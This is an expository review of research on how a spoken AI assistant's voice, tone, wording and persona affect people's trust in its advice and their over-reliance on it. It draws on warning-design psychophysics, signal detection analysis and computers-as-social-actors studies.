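# How an AI assistant's voice, tone and apparent authority affect whether people follow its advice

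## What it means to defer to a spoken adviser, and how deference is measured

A spoken adviser is a system that tells people by voice what to do or what is true, such as a cockpit alarm that uses words, a car's navigation, an assistant like Siri or Alexa, or a chatbot in voice mode. Its designers choose its pitch and pace, whether it sounds like a man or a woman, how firmly it phrases recommendations and whether it presents itself as an expert. Researchers in ergonomics, psychology and computer science have studied such choices for decades, at first mainly to get people to heed warnings. AI assistants add a difficulty that fire alarms hardly have, because they advise on almost anything and give wrong advice in the same fluent voice as right advice.

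In the winter of 2017–18, a volunteer in a Northeastern University laboratory read a scenario in which they took Xanax for an anxiety disorder, had trouble falling asleep, and had a friend who recommended melatonin. The volunteer asked a Google Home speaker whether it was all right to mix the two. Google Assistant read out a summary from a website. The summary listed Xanax among the drugs that melatonin always interacts with, described both as sedatives, and ended with a garbled sentence about the pair reducing anxiety when people take them together. The volunteer concluded, "I can take it together." An internist and a pharmacist rated the potential harm as severe.

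In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues asked 54 volunteers to put medical problems to Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant. Participants named an action they would take in 168 tasks. In 49 of these, the action could have caused some harm, including 27 in which it could have caused death. These ratings assume the worst case, and no participant carried out the action. The researchers also acknowledge that they wrote scenarios beyond the abilities of the assistants of the time.

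In early 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested the successors to those assistants on 20 false claims. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* reports that ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live each repeated the falsehood in about 5% of cases when the question was neutral. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 45% for ChatGPT and 50% for Gemini when testers deliberately asked for a false radio-style script, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. A listener who asks in good faith now has fair reason to go along with the voice most of the time, although some errors remain.

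The cause is unclear in the Xanax case. The voice may have made the answer seem more credible. The volunteer might also have misread the same muddled paragraph on a screen, or may have had no easy way to check it and wanted to finish. Distinguishing these explanations requires more specific terms than "trusting the AI".

### Deference, reliance and trust

Deference means letting a system's advice replace one's own judgement, while compliance means following a warning or instruction. A driver who brakes on hearing a spoken warning to brake has complied, but she has deferred only if she would have judged the road differently by herself. Reliance is acting on a system's advice, whether it is right or wrong, and over-reliance is acting on it when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so ignoring good advice is also a failure.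 One suspected cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to use an automated cue instead of checking other information.

Alarm researchers use "reliance" in a narrower sense. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, split responses to a warning system into compliance and reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, define compliance as acting when the alarm goes off and reliance as refraining from action while it stays silent. Leaving the house when the smoke detector sounds is compliance, and staying asleep because it has not sounded is reliance. The split is useful for alarms, but a chatbot rarely gives advice by staying silent, so "reliance" here has its wider sense except where an alarm study requires Meyer's.

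*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a system shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. Lee and See therefore write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by watching what people do.

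Trust ratings and reliance often move together. When Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort faulty products from sound ones with the help of an automated cue, higher trust ratings went with more use of the cue. But a trust rating cannot replace a measure of behaviour. The eight graduate students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) doubted AI answers but relied on them anyway, largely because a chatbot is always available and does not judge them. So few interviews can only illustrate the point. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites an experiment in which people enjoyed an AI search tool more even when their decisions with it were less accurate, and concludes that satisfaction and self-reported confidence are not sufficient proxies for appropriate reliance. So even if listeners rate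 a warm voice as more trustworthy, nobody yet knows whether they will follow its wrong advice.

### What a designer can change

Four features of a spoken adviser are easy to confuse. Modality is the channel in which the advice arrives, here speech or text. Prosody is the pitch, loudness, speed and intonation of speech. Wording is the choice of words. Lee and See, for example, contrast the software advice "You should definitely do this" with "Perhaps you should do this". Persona is the assistant's designed character, meaning its voice, name, manner and claimed role. A designer can change one feature without changing the others. The same warning about Xanax could be shown on a screen or spoken aloud, spoken in a flat or an alarmed tone, or presented as coming from "your pharmacy assistant" or a nameless device.

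These choices affect how the listener perceives the message and the speaker. Perceived urgency is how pressing the listener judges the message to be, usually on a rating scale. Perceived authority is the listener's impression that the speaker has the knowledge or standing to be obeyed. Either may rise without changing what the listener does.

Comparing whole products does not isolate any of the four. Participants in the study by Bickmore and colleagues trusted Siri most, and some explained that it gave them web pages to read, while the other two offered "just vocal snippets". Siri led to 27 potentially harmful actions, Google Assistant to 20 and Alexa to two. But Siri also led participants to act in more tasks, 100 against 57 for Google Assistant and 11 for Alexa. The harmful share was therefore lower for Siri (27%) than for Google Assistant (35%), and Alexa had too few cases to say much.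 The assistants differed in speech recognition, search and content as well as modality, so these shares cannot show what the voice contributed.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Someone who follows more advice may have become better at recognising good advice, or may just be more willing to accept any advice, good or bad. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, measures these separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. By oversight they mean a person's actual ability to notice a system's error and to reject or stop its output.

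Suppose every piece of advice leaves a listener with some impression of how right it seems. Right advice leaves a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, since some wrong answers sound plausible and some right ones sound odd. The listener accepts whatever passes a private threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression that right advice makes and the average impression that wrong advice makes. Response bias, written c, is where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between those averages. Let H be the share of right advice that a person follows and F the share of wrong advice. Then:

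d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A person with a d′ of zero follows wrong advice as often as right advice. A negative c means that a person tends to accept advice whatever its quality, and a positive c means that they tend to refuse it. The formulas assume that people's impressions of right advice and of wrong advice vary equally, which is not always true of real data.

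In an invented example, people answer yes/no questions using advice that some read and others hear. Readers follow 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, while listeners follow 90% and 60%. If the adviser is right on 90 questions out of 100, readers follow it on 72 of those and reject it on six of the ten where it is wrong. With only two answers to choose from, rejecting wrong advice gives the right one, so readers get 78 questions correct. In general, final accuracy is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F), where p is the adviser's accuracy and H and F are the proportions of right and wrong advice that people follow.

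| Adviser's accuracy | Readers' final accuracy | Listeners' final accuracy | Errors accepted per 100 questions, readers | Errors accepted per 100 questions, listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 85% | 4 | 6 |
| two-thirds | 73% | 73% | 13 | 20 |
| 60% | 72% | 70% | 16 | 24 |

Listeners score much higher than readers when the adviser is good and slightly lower when it is poor. The two groups score the same when the adviser is right two times in three. In every row, listeners accept 50% more errors than readers, so by the definition above they over-rely more, even where they score better. Someone who always followed the 90% adviser would score 90%, higher than either group.

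In this example, the voice barely changes how well people judge the advice. Sensitivity falls only from about 1.10 to 1.03. Bias shifts much more, from about −0.29 to −0.77, which means that listeners have lowered their threshold for following the advice.

Whether that is bad also depends on how much harm a mistake does. The table counts rejecting a good answer and accepting a bad one as equal losses. If accepting a bad answer does five times as much damage, as it easily might with sedatives, the voice helps listeners only when the adviser is more than about 91% accurate, rather than 67%. With the 90% accurate adviser, the voice would then leave listeners slightly worse off.

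### What a study must include

Higher compliance by itself does not show over-reliance. Imagine a second voice that, as before, raises how often people follow right advice from 80% to 90%, but leaves how often they follow wrong advice at 40%. Sensitivity would rise to about 1.53, and nobody could reasonably object to such a voice. An experiment that gave only right advice could not distinguish the two voices, because both would produce the same ten-point rise. To show that a voice causes over-reliance, a study has to give people some wrong advice, count how often they follow it, and compare that with a condition that differs only in the feature being tested. It must also report how often people follow right advice, to show whether their judgement or their readiness to follow advice has changed.

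Few records from ordinary use meet that standard. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges and carried on in the remaining 71%. These figures do not show how often users relied too heavily on the chatbot, because the transcripts do not establish which answers were right, and a user who carried on may have checked elsewhere.

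In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin had students answer 30 hard quiz questions with help from a simulated text chatbot that was set up to give false answers to nine of them, in either neutral or polite wording. Measured with variants of d′ and c that do not assume bell curves, polite wording raised sensitivity slightly, from 0.79 to 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It also made students more cautious, raising bias from 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale from −1 to +1. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the effect. The effect is small and concerns written words, but experiments on voices need this design.

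Percentages from different studies also have to be compared with care, because researchers divide by different things. The invented example counts every question, including those on which the person would have agreed with the adviser anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts only the cases where the person's own answer and the AI's conflict, which is a closer measure of deference. Across ten datasets and more than 41,000 judgements, on tasks from skin cancer to deepfakes, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the conflicts where it was right and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong. The formulas give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6 for those overall rates. These people were poor at telling good advice from bad and, if anything, took too little of it, since the AI was right 77% of the time. A voice that made them more willing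 to listen might help them on balance, while also leading them to accept more wrong answers.

Researchers disagree about what would make a voice lead people to defer. Specialists in warnings emphasize the sound and wording of the message, which make it seem urgent and so prompt people to act. Social psychologists emphasize the impression of a speaker, and expect people to grant a machine's voice the authority they would grant a person who sounded like that. Automation researchers think deference depends mainly on how reliable the system has been and how much effort it takes to check, so the voice would have little effect when those are equal.

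## The view from warning research: the sound and wording drive the response

Cockpits were given voice warnings because pilots already had too many lights and sounds to attend to. In 1961 the US Air Force fitted its B-58 bombers with experimental recorded voice warnings, and the pilots responded very favourably. The Aerospace Medical Research Laboratory's *Voice Warning Systems* explains that signals can overwhelm a fighter pilot in combat, so each message should carry more information and the system should hold back any message that is not essential. *A Systematic Approach to Advanced Cockpit Warning Systems*, a NASA-funded study from the 1970s by Williams and Simpson, reports that British Airways preferred voices for dangers that call for quick action, because bells and buzzers often startle a crew and convey little information. The 50 airline pilots whom Williams and Simpson surveyed would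 accept voices for the most urgent warnings, provided that false alarms were rare, but did not want them for routine information.

Ergonomists later turned this practice into a method. Judy Edworthy, Elizabeth Hellier and Michael Wogalter, among others, hold that designers can control how urgent a message seems through its sound and wording, and that people respond to that urgency. On this view, it hardly matters whether listeners imagine a person behind the voice. A fast, high-pitched "Danger" should get a quicker and more compliant response than a slow "Note", even from people who know that a machine is speaking.

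### Measuring urgency

Many older alarms conveyed urgency by being loud, which made it hard for a crew to talk just when they needed to. Hellier and Edworthy (1989), in *Quantifying the Perceived Urgency of Auditory Warnings*, wanted to convey it through the pattern of the sound instead, and for that they had to know how much each change in the pattern was worth. They used a law that the psychologist S. S. Stevens had proposed in 1957 to relate the physical strength of a stimulus to the strength of the sensation:

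perceived urgency = k × parameter^m

The parameter is something a designer can set, such as the number of times a sound repeats. The constant k only fixes the units of the rating scale. The exponent m gives the strength of the effect. Doubling the parameter doubles the perceived urgency if m is 1, less than doubles it if m is below 1, and more than doubles it if m is above 1. The law becomes a straight line with slope m on a graph with logarithmic axes, so researchers can test it by checking whether the ratings fall on a line.

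Twelve psychology students listened to equally loud bursts of tone, each lasting about two seconds or less. They first ranked the bursts by urgency, then rated each from 0 to 100, with 100 as the most urgent sound they could imagine. More repetitions, faster pulses and longer bursts all raised the ratings. The exponents were 0.69 for repetitions, 0.61 for speed and 0.49 for length, and straight lines accounted for at least 99% of the variation in the average ratings.

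The fitted equation for repetitions was 22.13 × repetitions^0.69. One repetition gets a rating of about 22, and each doubling of the repetitions multiplies the rating by about 1.61, so two get 36 and four get 58. Six, the most that the students heard, get 76. Doubling the rating takes about 2.7 times as many repetitions. The equation should not be extended far beyond six repetitions, since it gives nine a rating of 101 on a scale that stops at 100.

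Repeating a sound at a fixed speed also makes it longer, so some of the effect of repetition may be an effect of length. In a further experiment, Hellier and Edworthy raised repetitions and speed together while keeping the length roughly constant. The students agreed on the ranking even more closely than before. A designer can therefore make a warning much more urgent without making it longer, which matters when the listener has only seconds to act.

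### From tones to spoken words

Park and Jang (1999), in *Effects of Synthesized Voice Warning Parameters on Perceived Urgency*, applied the same method to a three-word car warning about an oil leak. Their 20 listeners, half native speakers of English and half Koreans who had studied English for over ten years, drew a line and wrote a number in proportion to how urgent each version sounded. Hellier, Weedon and colleagues (2000), in *Using Psychophysics to Design Speech Warnings*, then used the method with the words "Deadly", "Danger", "Warning", "Caution" and "Note", which a computer voice spoke at different speeds. The table shows the exponents for speech beside those for tones. The last column is calculated from the formula.

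| What the designer changes | Exponent | Increase needed to double rated urgency | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a tone burst | 0.49 | 4.1 times | Hellier and Edworthy |
| Speed of tone pulses | 0.61 | 3.1 times | Hellier and Edworthy |
| Repetitions of a tone pattern | 0.69 | 2.7 times | Hellier and Edworthy |
| Pitch of a voice (native speakers) | 0.88 | 2.2 times | Park and Jang |
| Pitch of a voice (Korean speakers) | 1.06 | 1.9 times | Park and Jang |
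| Speed of a voice | 1.69 | 1.5 times | Park and Jang |

By these figures, a voice that speeds up from 140 to 210 words a minute sounds about twice as urgent. Speed appears to matter far more in speech than in tones, although the two exponents are not strictly comparable. Hellier and Edworthy tied their ratings to a scale with a fixed maximum and varied the speed of the tones more than fivefold, while Park and Jang varied speech rate less than twofold. The figure for speech also comes from a single phrase in a quiet room. The Korean listeners reacted more strongly to pitch, so a voice tuned on one group may sound more urgent to another.

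People who are alarmed usually choose alarming words and say them in an alarmed tone, so the effects of wording and tone are hard to tell apart. To separate them, Weedon, Hellier and colleagues (2000), in *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings*, collected ratings of warning words that speakers had read in urgent, non-urgent and monotone styles. They measured how the recordings differed acoustically and built synthetic versions with the same differences. Hellier, Edworthy and colleagues followed the same plan in a fuller 2002 study, *The perceived urgency of speech warnings*, with actors reading the words. An actor who tries to sound urgent changes many things at once, possibly including some that no one thought to measure. Two synthetic versions of "Danger" differ only in the few properties that the researchers chose to copy, so any difference in the ratings must come from those properties.

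The predicted differences appeared in the ratings of the synthetic words. Much of the urgency in a human voice therefore comes from a few features that a speech synthesizer can reproduce. The choice of word also matters, and listeners rate "Danger" as more urgent than "Note". However, Edworthy, Walters and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing Speech and Nonspeech Warnings*, found no significant overall difference in urgency between three spoken warnings and three sounds without words.

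By far the largest test of spoken urgency concerns self-driving cars that need the driver to take back control. Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2017), in *Analyzing crowdsourced ratings of speech-based take-over requests for automated driving*, analysed answers from 2,669 people in 95 countries, recruited online. They made 140 recordings with a speech synthesizer. Most used the phrase "Take over, please" in one of six voices, at one of nine speeds, with or without the noise of a moving car. Others used 13 different phrases. Each participant rated ten randomly chosen recordings from 1 to 5 for urgency, commandingness, pleasantness and ease of understanding.

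Faster speech sounded more urgent and more commanding in all six voices. Pleasantness rose and then fell as the speech got faster, peaking at a different speed for each voice. Tone also affected urgency, which averaged 2.95 for one synthetic male voice in its ordinary tone and 3.34 when it seemed to be shouting from a distance. Listeners found the shouting version the least pleasant of the six and the hardest to understand, perhaps only because that recording was quieter.

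The choice of phrase also clearly affected urgency. "Take over immediately" and "Danger: take over" ranked highest, and "Could you please take over?" ranked lowest. Across the 14 phrases, average urgency rose with average commandingness (a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match) and fell with average pleasantness (−0.72). These correlations compare phrases, so they do not show that a person who finds a given phrase especially urgent also finds it especially commanding. With only 14 phrases, the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around −0.72 runs from about −0.9 to −0.3.

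The link with commandingness is the most suggestive result for AI advice, because a commanding phrase comes close to what this field calls perceived authority. Designers who make a request sound urgent seem likely to make it sound like an order too. But the survey did not define "commanding" for participants, and a person can sound commanding without seeming knowledgeable. Bazilinskyy and de Winter also note that their participants were not driving and that the study did not measure response times.

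Urgency ratings depend on more than sound. *Perception of urgency and alarm design*, a 2002 conference paper, confirmed that acoustic properties affect how urgent artificial alarms seem, but did not find the same for real alarms. This is probably because listeners' ideas of what a sound stands for interact with the sound itself. Someone who has used the same assistant for a year brings such ideas to its voice, and the exponents above do not account for them.

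### What people do when they hear a warning

The best evidence that a voice changes behaviour comes from Wogalter and Young's *Behavioural compliance to voice and print warnings* (1991), which counted how many people followed a warning in two laboratory experiments and a test in a shopping mall. Compliance was highest with voice and print together, lower with voice alone, and lowest with print alone. Wogalter, Kalsher and Racicot (1993) also found that adding a spoken warning raised compliance. Because these experiments measured what people did, they are stronger evidence here than ratings.

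They do not show why the voice helped. A shopper who never looks at a sign cannot comply with it, but will probably hear a loudspeaker. Using both voice and print also repeats the message. The gain may therefore have come entirely from more people noticing the warning, which would matter less with an assistant because someone who has just asked it a question is already paying attention. To show that a voice also persuades, an experiment would have to compare people who had all taken in the message.

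People respond faster to urgent warnings. In *The Relationship between Task Performance, Reaction Time, and Perceived Urgency* (Edworthy, Hellier and colleagues, 2000), participants doing a tracking task responded sooner to highly urgent sounds than to others. Bazilinskyy and de Winter cite an experiment by Politis and colleagues (2015) in which drivers reacted 1.3 seconds faster to urgent spoken requests to take over than to non-urgent ones. The urgent requests announced an imminent collision, while the non-urgent ones mentioned a weak GPS signal and asked whether the driver wanted to take over. Drivers would react faster to a collision warning whatever its tone, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of tone of voice.

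*Listen Out! Behavioural and Subjective Responses to Verbal Warnings* (Ljungberg, Parmentier and colleagues, 2012) comes closer to isolating the effect of the voice. Participants tried to remember items on a screen while an occasional spoken word interrupted them. An urgent intonation disrupted their memory more than the word's emotional content did, though only for the item that came straight after. Participants in separate experiments rated the same words, and the ratings followed the same pattern. An urgent voice evidently captures attention whether or not the listener wants it to, as the warning designers' theory requires. For a listener who is trying to check advice, this is a brief distraction.

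Faster responses do not always lead to better outcomes. *Urgency Coding Validations* (Lewis, Eisert and colleagues, 2017), a study for the US road-safety regulator, tested collision warnings that used tones without words. On a real road in ordinary cabin noise, between 84% and 98% of drivers recognised a tone as an alarm if it met the main criteria for urgency. In a moving simulator, drivers who heard the most carefully designed tone braked sooner than drivers who got no warning. Those who still crashed were going 31 miles an hour on average, compared with 45 without the warning. That roughly halves the energy of the crash, which grows with the square of the speed. Yet the share of drivers who crashed did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the high alarm ratings would have led a designer to expect a larger effect.

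### Matching urgency to the hazard

None of these researchers recommends making every message as urgent as possible. Hellier and Edworthy wanted to measure urgency so that designers could match it to the situation, keeping the most urgent sounds for the most serious dangers. This also helps the crew tell which alarm to deal with first when several go off together. Park and Jang warn that listeners may come to regard a voice that is too urgent for its message as "crying wolf". In a second experiment, Edworthy and Hellier's group had participants do sums when they heard a warning. In some conditions, performance fell when the warning's urgency did not match the sum's difficulty.

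A warning that is too urgent can also do harm the first time it is heard. Baldwin and May (2005), in *Verbal Collision Avoidance Messages of Varying Perceived Urgency Reduce Crashes*, put drivers into dangerous situations in a simulator and gave them spoken warnings that varied in wording and loudness. A loud "notice" and a quiet "danger", both moderately urgent, were the most effective. Baldwin (2007), in *Acoustic and Semantic Warning Parameters Impact Vehicle Crash Rates*, likewise reports that spoken warnings of intermediate urgency reduced crashes significantly more than those of low or high urgency, and worked particularly well for drivers over 65.

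Urgency ratings keep rising as the voice gets faster or louder, but useful action seems to peak somewhere in the middle. This is a problem for a simple version of the theory, in which more urgency always produces more of the desired response. An extremely urgent warning might startle drivers into braking or swerving badly, which would still fit the broader theory that sound and wording drive the response. But designers can't choose the best setting from urgency ratings alone.

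### From warnings to advice

The evidence for the warning designers' view is strong on perception, fairly good on attention and speed of response, and weaker on compliance. Twelve students in a laboratory and thousands of people online judged faster signals more urgent, and synthetic speech reproduces the effect. The evidence is harder to apply to AI advice because the warnings in the compliance experiments were accurate, so those experiments cannot show whether a voice also makes people follow wrong advice more often.

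This gap matters little to a warning designer. Putting on safety gloves needlessly takes a few seconds, but someone who ignores a true warning may lose the use of a hand. If the injury is a thousand times worse than the inconvenience, it makes sense to comply even when only one warning in 500 is true. Warning researchers therefore had good reason to treat higher compliance as success. With advice about medicines or money, following a wrong answer can do more harm than ignoring a right one.

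An assistant's answers are also often much longer than the messages in these experiments, which ran from one word to a short sentence and called for an act that listeners already knew how to do, such as braking. A 150-word answer lasts more than a minute at 140 words a minute. It contains reasons and qualifications that the listener can weigh, and the listener can often ask a further question before acting. The disruption that Ljungberg and colleagues measured affected a single item in a memory task. It may fade long before the end of such an answer, or an urgent tone may keep renewing it. A voice that stayed urgent throughout might also irritate people enough that they turn it off.

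With those reservations, the warning view predicts that listeners will rate advice as more pressing when an assistant speaks quickly and urgently, and about twice as pressing if it talks 50% faster than usual. They should also act on the advice sooner and more often. Because the speed of a voice carries no information about whether the advice is right, they should follow more of both right and wrong advice. In signal detection terms, their bias should move towards acceptance while their sensitivity stays about the same. The effect should be weaker or even reversed at extreme settings, as in Baldwin's simulator, and it should wear off if the assistant sounds urgent about everything.

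The view also implies that a polite, pleasant assistant should be easier to resist than a brusque one, since the phrases people found pleasant were mostly those they found least urgent. The experiment by Pak and colleagues loosely fits this, as their polite chatbot made students slightly more cautious about its answers. But the chatbot used text, so speed and pitch played no part.

Matching an assistant's urgency to the hazard, as warning researchers advise, could still lead people to follow wrong advice, because how serious a hazard is doesn't determine whether the advice is accurate. An assistant that sounded calm about recipes and urgent about drug interactions would get the most compliance on the questions where a wrong answer does the most damage.

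Matching urgency to the system's chance of being right would work better. Suppose listeners follow 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones in a calm voice, and an urgent voice raises these to 91% and 60%. If the assistant used the urgent voice for 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, listeners would follow about 88% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones. Their sensitivity would rise from about 1.10 to 1.26 because the tone would now be related to the quality of the advice. This only works if the system can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, and even then people would accept some errors in the urgent voice that they would have rejected in a calm one.

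## The view from social psychology: a voice makes the machine seem like a person

Crews of the B-58 bomber called its recorded warning system "Sexy Sally", and pilots of the later F-15 fighter called theirs "Bitching Betty", according to Nautilus' *How Talking Machines Got Their Voices* (2025). Warning researchers explain a voice's effect by its speed, pitch and wording, and their theory doesn't depend on such nicknames. Social psychologists find the nicknames more significant. They expect people to treat a talking machine much as they treat a person, with similar courtesy and readiness to believe, because until recently almost every voice came from a person.

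Synthetic voices now give people many more social cues to respond to. In October 2026 the payments company Block previewed Dessa, a speech model that listens while it talks, interrupts and laughs in mid-sentence. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, points out that listeners used to know from a robotic voice that nobody was there. But the psychologists think that people respond socially even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Telling listeners that they are hearing an AI leaves the social cues in place, as *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* notes, though it may change how they interpret them.

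### Computers as social actors

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass developed this idea in the 1990s under the name "computers are social actors". Heyselaar (2023) sets out their reasoning in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. For nearly all of human evolution, only living creatures, mostly other humans, behaved in richly social ways, so people evolved fast, automatic reactions to social behaviour. Computers began to produce similar behaviour only a few decades ago, too recently for the brain to have evolved a separate way of handling it. Praise from a computer therefore sets off the same automatic reaction as praise from a person.

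Reeves and Nass held that this happens to everyone, whatever their age or knowledge of computers. They distinguished it from anthropomorphism, the conscious belief that a machine has human qualities. Someone may sincerely deny that a computer has feelings and still behave as if it did. They argued that "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic", because people start by accepting what seems real as real.

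Nass and colleagues published their best-known experiment in 1994. It relied on people's tendency to be kinder when they evaluate someone face to face than when they give their opinion to a third party. Stanford students worked through 20 facts about American culture on a computer and then took a 12-question test. The computer told all of them that they had got eight answers right, and praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the computer on the same machine, and ten on an identical machine in another room, using a scale from 1 to 9 for adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly". The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. Ratings on the same machine also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign that students were telling white lies.

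The computer had no voice or face and called itself "this computer" rather than "I". If students were tactful with a machine like that, people ought to be far more tactful with a talking assistant. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* describes later experiments in which people preferred computers that flattered them, liked a computer better when it praised other computers than when it praised itself, and cooperated more with one on their own colour-coded team.

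But people can be polite to a computer without deferring to it. The students who moved to the second machine gave a lower opinion, which was presumably closer to what they really thought. The social reaction changed what people told the computer, but perhaps not what they thought of it. A polite user might likewise thank an assistant for its advice and ignore it. For a voice to cause over-reliance, people would have to carry over a different habit, presuming that a speaker is telling the truth, which the politeness experiment did not test.

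### From a voice to a judgement of credibility

In *The MAIN Model*, S. Shyam Sundar (2008), a communication researcher at Penn State, observes that people have too much information to assess it all carefully, so they rely on rules of thumb, or heuristics. MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, four kinds of capability in digital media. Each capability gives users cues that trigger heuristics. Users rely on these heuristics to estimate the content's quality, and that estimate contributes to their judgement of its credibility.

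A user applies a heuristic only if they notice the cue, have the rule ready in memory and find it relevant to the decision. Often the user is unaware of the process and reports only that the message seems credible. The table applies some of Sundar's heuristics to a spoken assistant.

| What the listener notices | Rule of thumb | Likely effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|
| The answer sounds lifelike | Realism: trust what resembles real life over what one merely reads | Higher |
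| Somebody seems to be there | Social presence: respond as one would to a person | Higher, mainly on personal or emotional matters |
| The assistant presents itself as a specialist | Authority: experts are usually right | Higher |
| The voice sounds mechanical | Machine: a machine has no bias | Higher where objectivity matters |
| The voice seems showy | Bells and whistles: all flash and no substance | Lower |

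The fourth row suggests that seeming more human does not always make a source more credible. Sundar and Nass showed people identical online news stories and varied only who had supposedly chosen them. Readers rated the stories higher in quality when they thought a computer, rather than news editors, had chosen them. A warm, lifelike voice might therefore make an assistant somewhat less credible on a question of fact but somewhat more credible on a question about grief. Sundar also acknowledges that in several studies college-age participants judged text, with or without pictures, more favourably than audio or video. He suggests that text reminded them of newspapers, which have stricter editors than broadcasters do.

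That explanation is reasonable, but the model's rules can predict opposite effects, so a researcher can use them to explain almost any result afterwards. The model makes a prediction only when someone specifies beforehand which heuristic a voice will trigger. Sundar has since done this for written chatbots. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Sundar and Maggie Liao found that a conversational style weakens people's belief that machines lack human intuition.

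### Adding a voice to written answers

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested the effect of a voice directly. They had 2,165 American adults ask a simulated chatbot 20 set questions about health, medicines, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone read the same answers on a screen, and half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Separately, half got answers that began "Here's what I found" and half got "Here's what the system found". After each answer, participants rated its accuracy, how risky it would be if the system had got it wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end they rated the system as a whole.

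| Rating | Effect of adding a voice | Effect of "I" instead of "the system" |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (5 to 25) | Higher by about 0.7 points | None |
| Accuracy of the answers | Higher | None overall; higher for medicines, lower for careers |
| Risk if the answer were wrong | None | None overall; lower for medicines, higher for careers |
| Intention to check elsewhere | None overall | None overall |
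| Trustworthiness of the system | None | None |

The voice modestly increased accuracy ratings. In the fitted model, a typical participant would call an answer "completely accurate" about 38% of the time with the voice and 33% without it. For answers about medicines, the increase was roughly half the average increase.

This effect is also less certain than the standard error of 0.004 reported by Cohn and colleagues implies. Each participant used only one version of the system, and some rated accuracy much more generously than others, so a sample of this size should give a standard error of about 0.035. The standard errors in the models for risk and checking are about that size, at 0.03 and 0.04. With an error of 0.035, the effect is still about 2.8 standard errors from zero, so it is probably real. The differences in the voice's effect between topics, including the smaller gain for medicines,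 are only borderline significant if their standard errors are also similar to those in the other two models.

The null results matter as much for the theory. If a voice made people less wary, they should have been less inclined to check, but they reported no such change. There could still be a small effect, since the estimate is compatible with a voice reducing the odds of a firmer intention to check by about a fifth. The lack of an effect on perceived risk is less informative, because the question was about how bad an error would be, and hearing a voice gives people no reason to think a wrong dose is harmless.

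Participants who found the system more human-like also rated it as more trustworthy. This gives the theory only limited support, because one of the five items in the human-likeness score asked how competent the system seemed, so some of the link comes from how the score was constructed. Reeves and Nass would also say that a questionnaire about human-likeness measures conscious anthropomorphism, which they explicitly distinguished from the automatic reaction.

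These results are all ratings, and nobody acted on an answer. The experiment did not vary whether the answers were right, so it cannot show whether the voice made errors harder to spot. It also compared text alone with text and speech together, but did not test speech alone. Cohn and colleagues nevertheless recommend adding a voice only when a system has high confidence in its information, or else making the voice sound uncertain.

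### Enjoyment and attachment

A voice might also affect people more slowly, by making them enjoy an assistant and stop worrying about it. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, published in October 2026, describes a survey in which Andrew Chen and colleagues questioned 277 voice assistant users. They analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how attitudes are related, directly or through one another. Users who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness had no direct link with perceived risk. Chen suggests that people cannot easily assess the technology behind the voice, so they go by how it makes them feel.

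A survey can't establish that order of events. People who never worried about security may therefore enjoy their assistants more and describe them in friendlier terms. Security is also different from accuracy, so someone may be relaxed about a microphone in the kitchen and still look up whether melatonin is safe with Xanax.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial, which is better suited to finding causes. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some talked to a neutral, professional voice, and some talked to a more expressive voice designed to engage them emotionally. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one.

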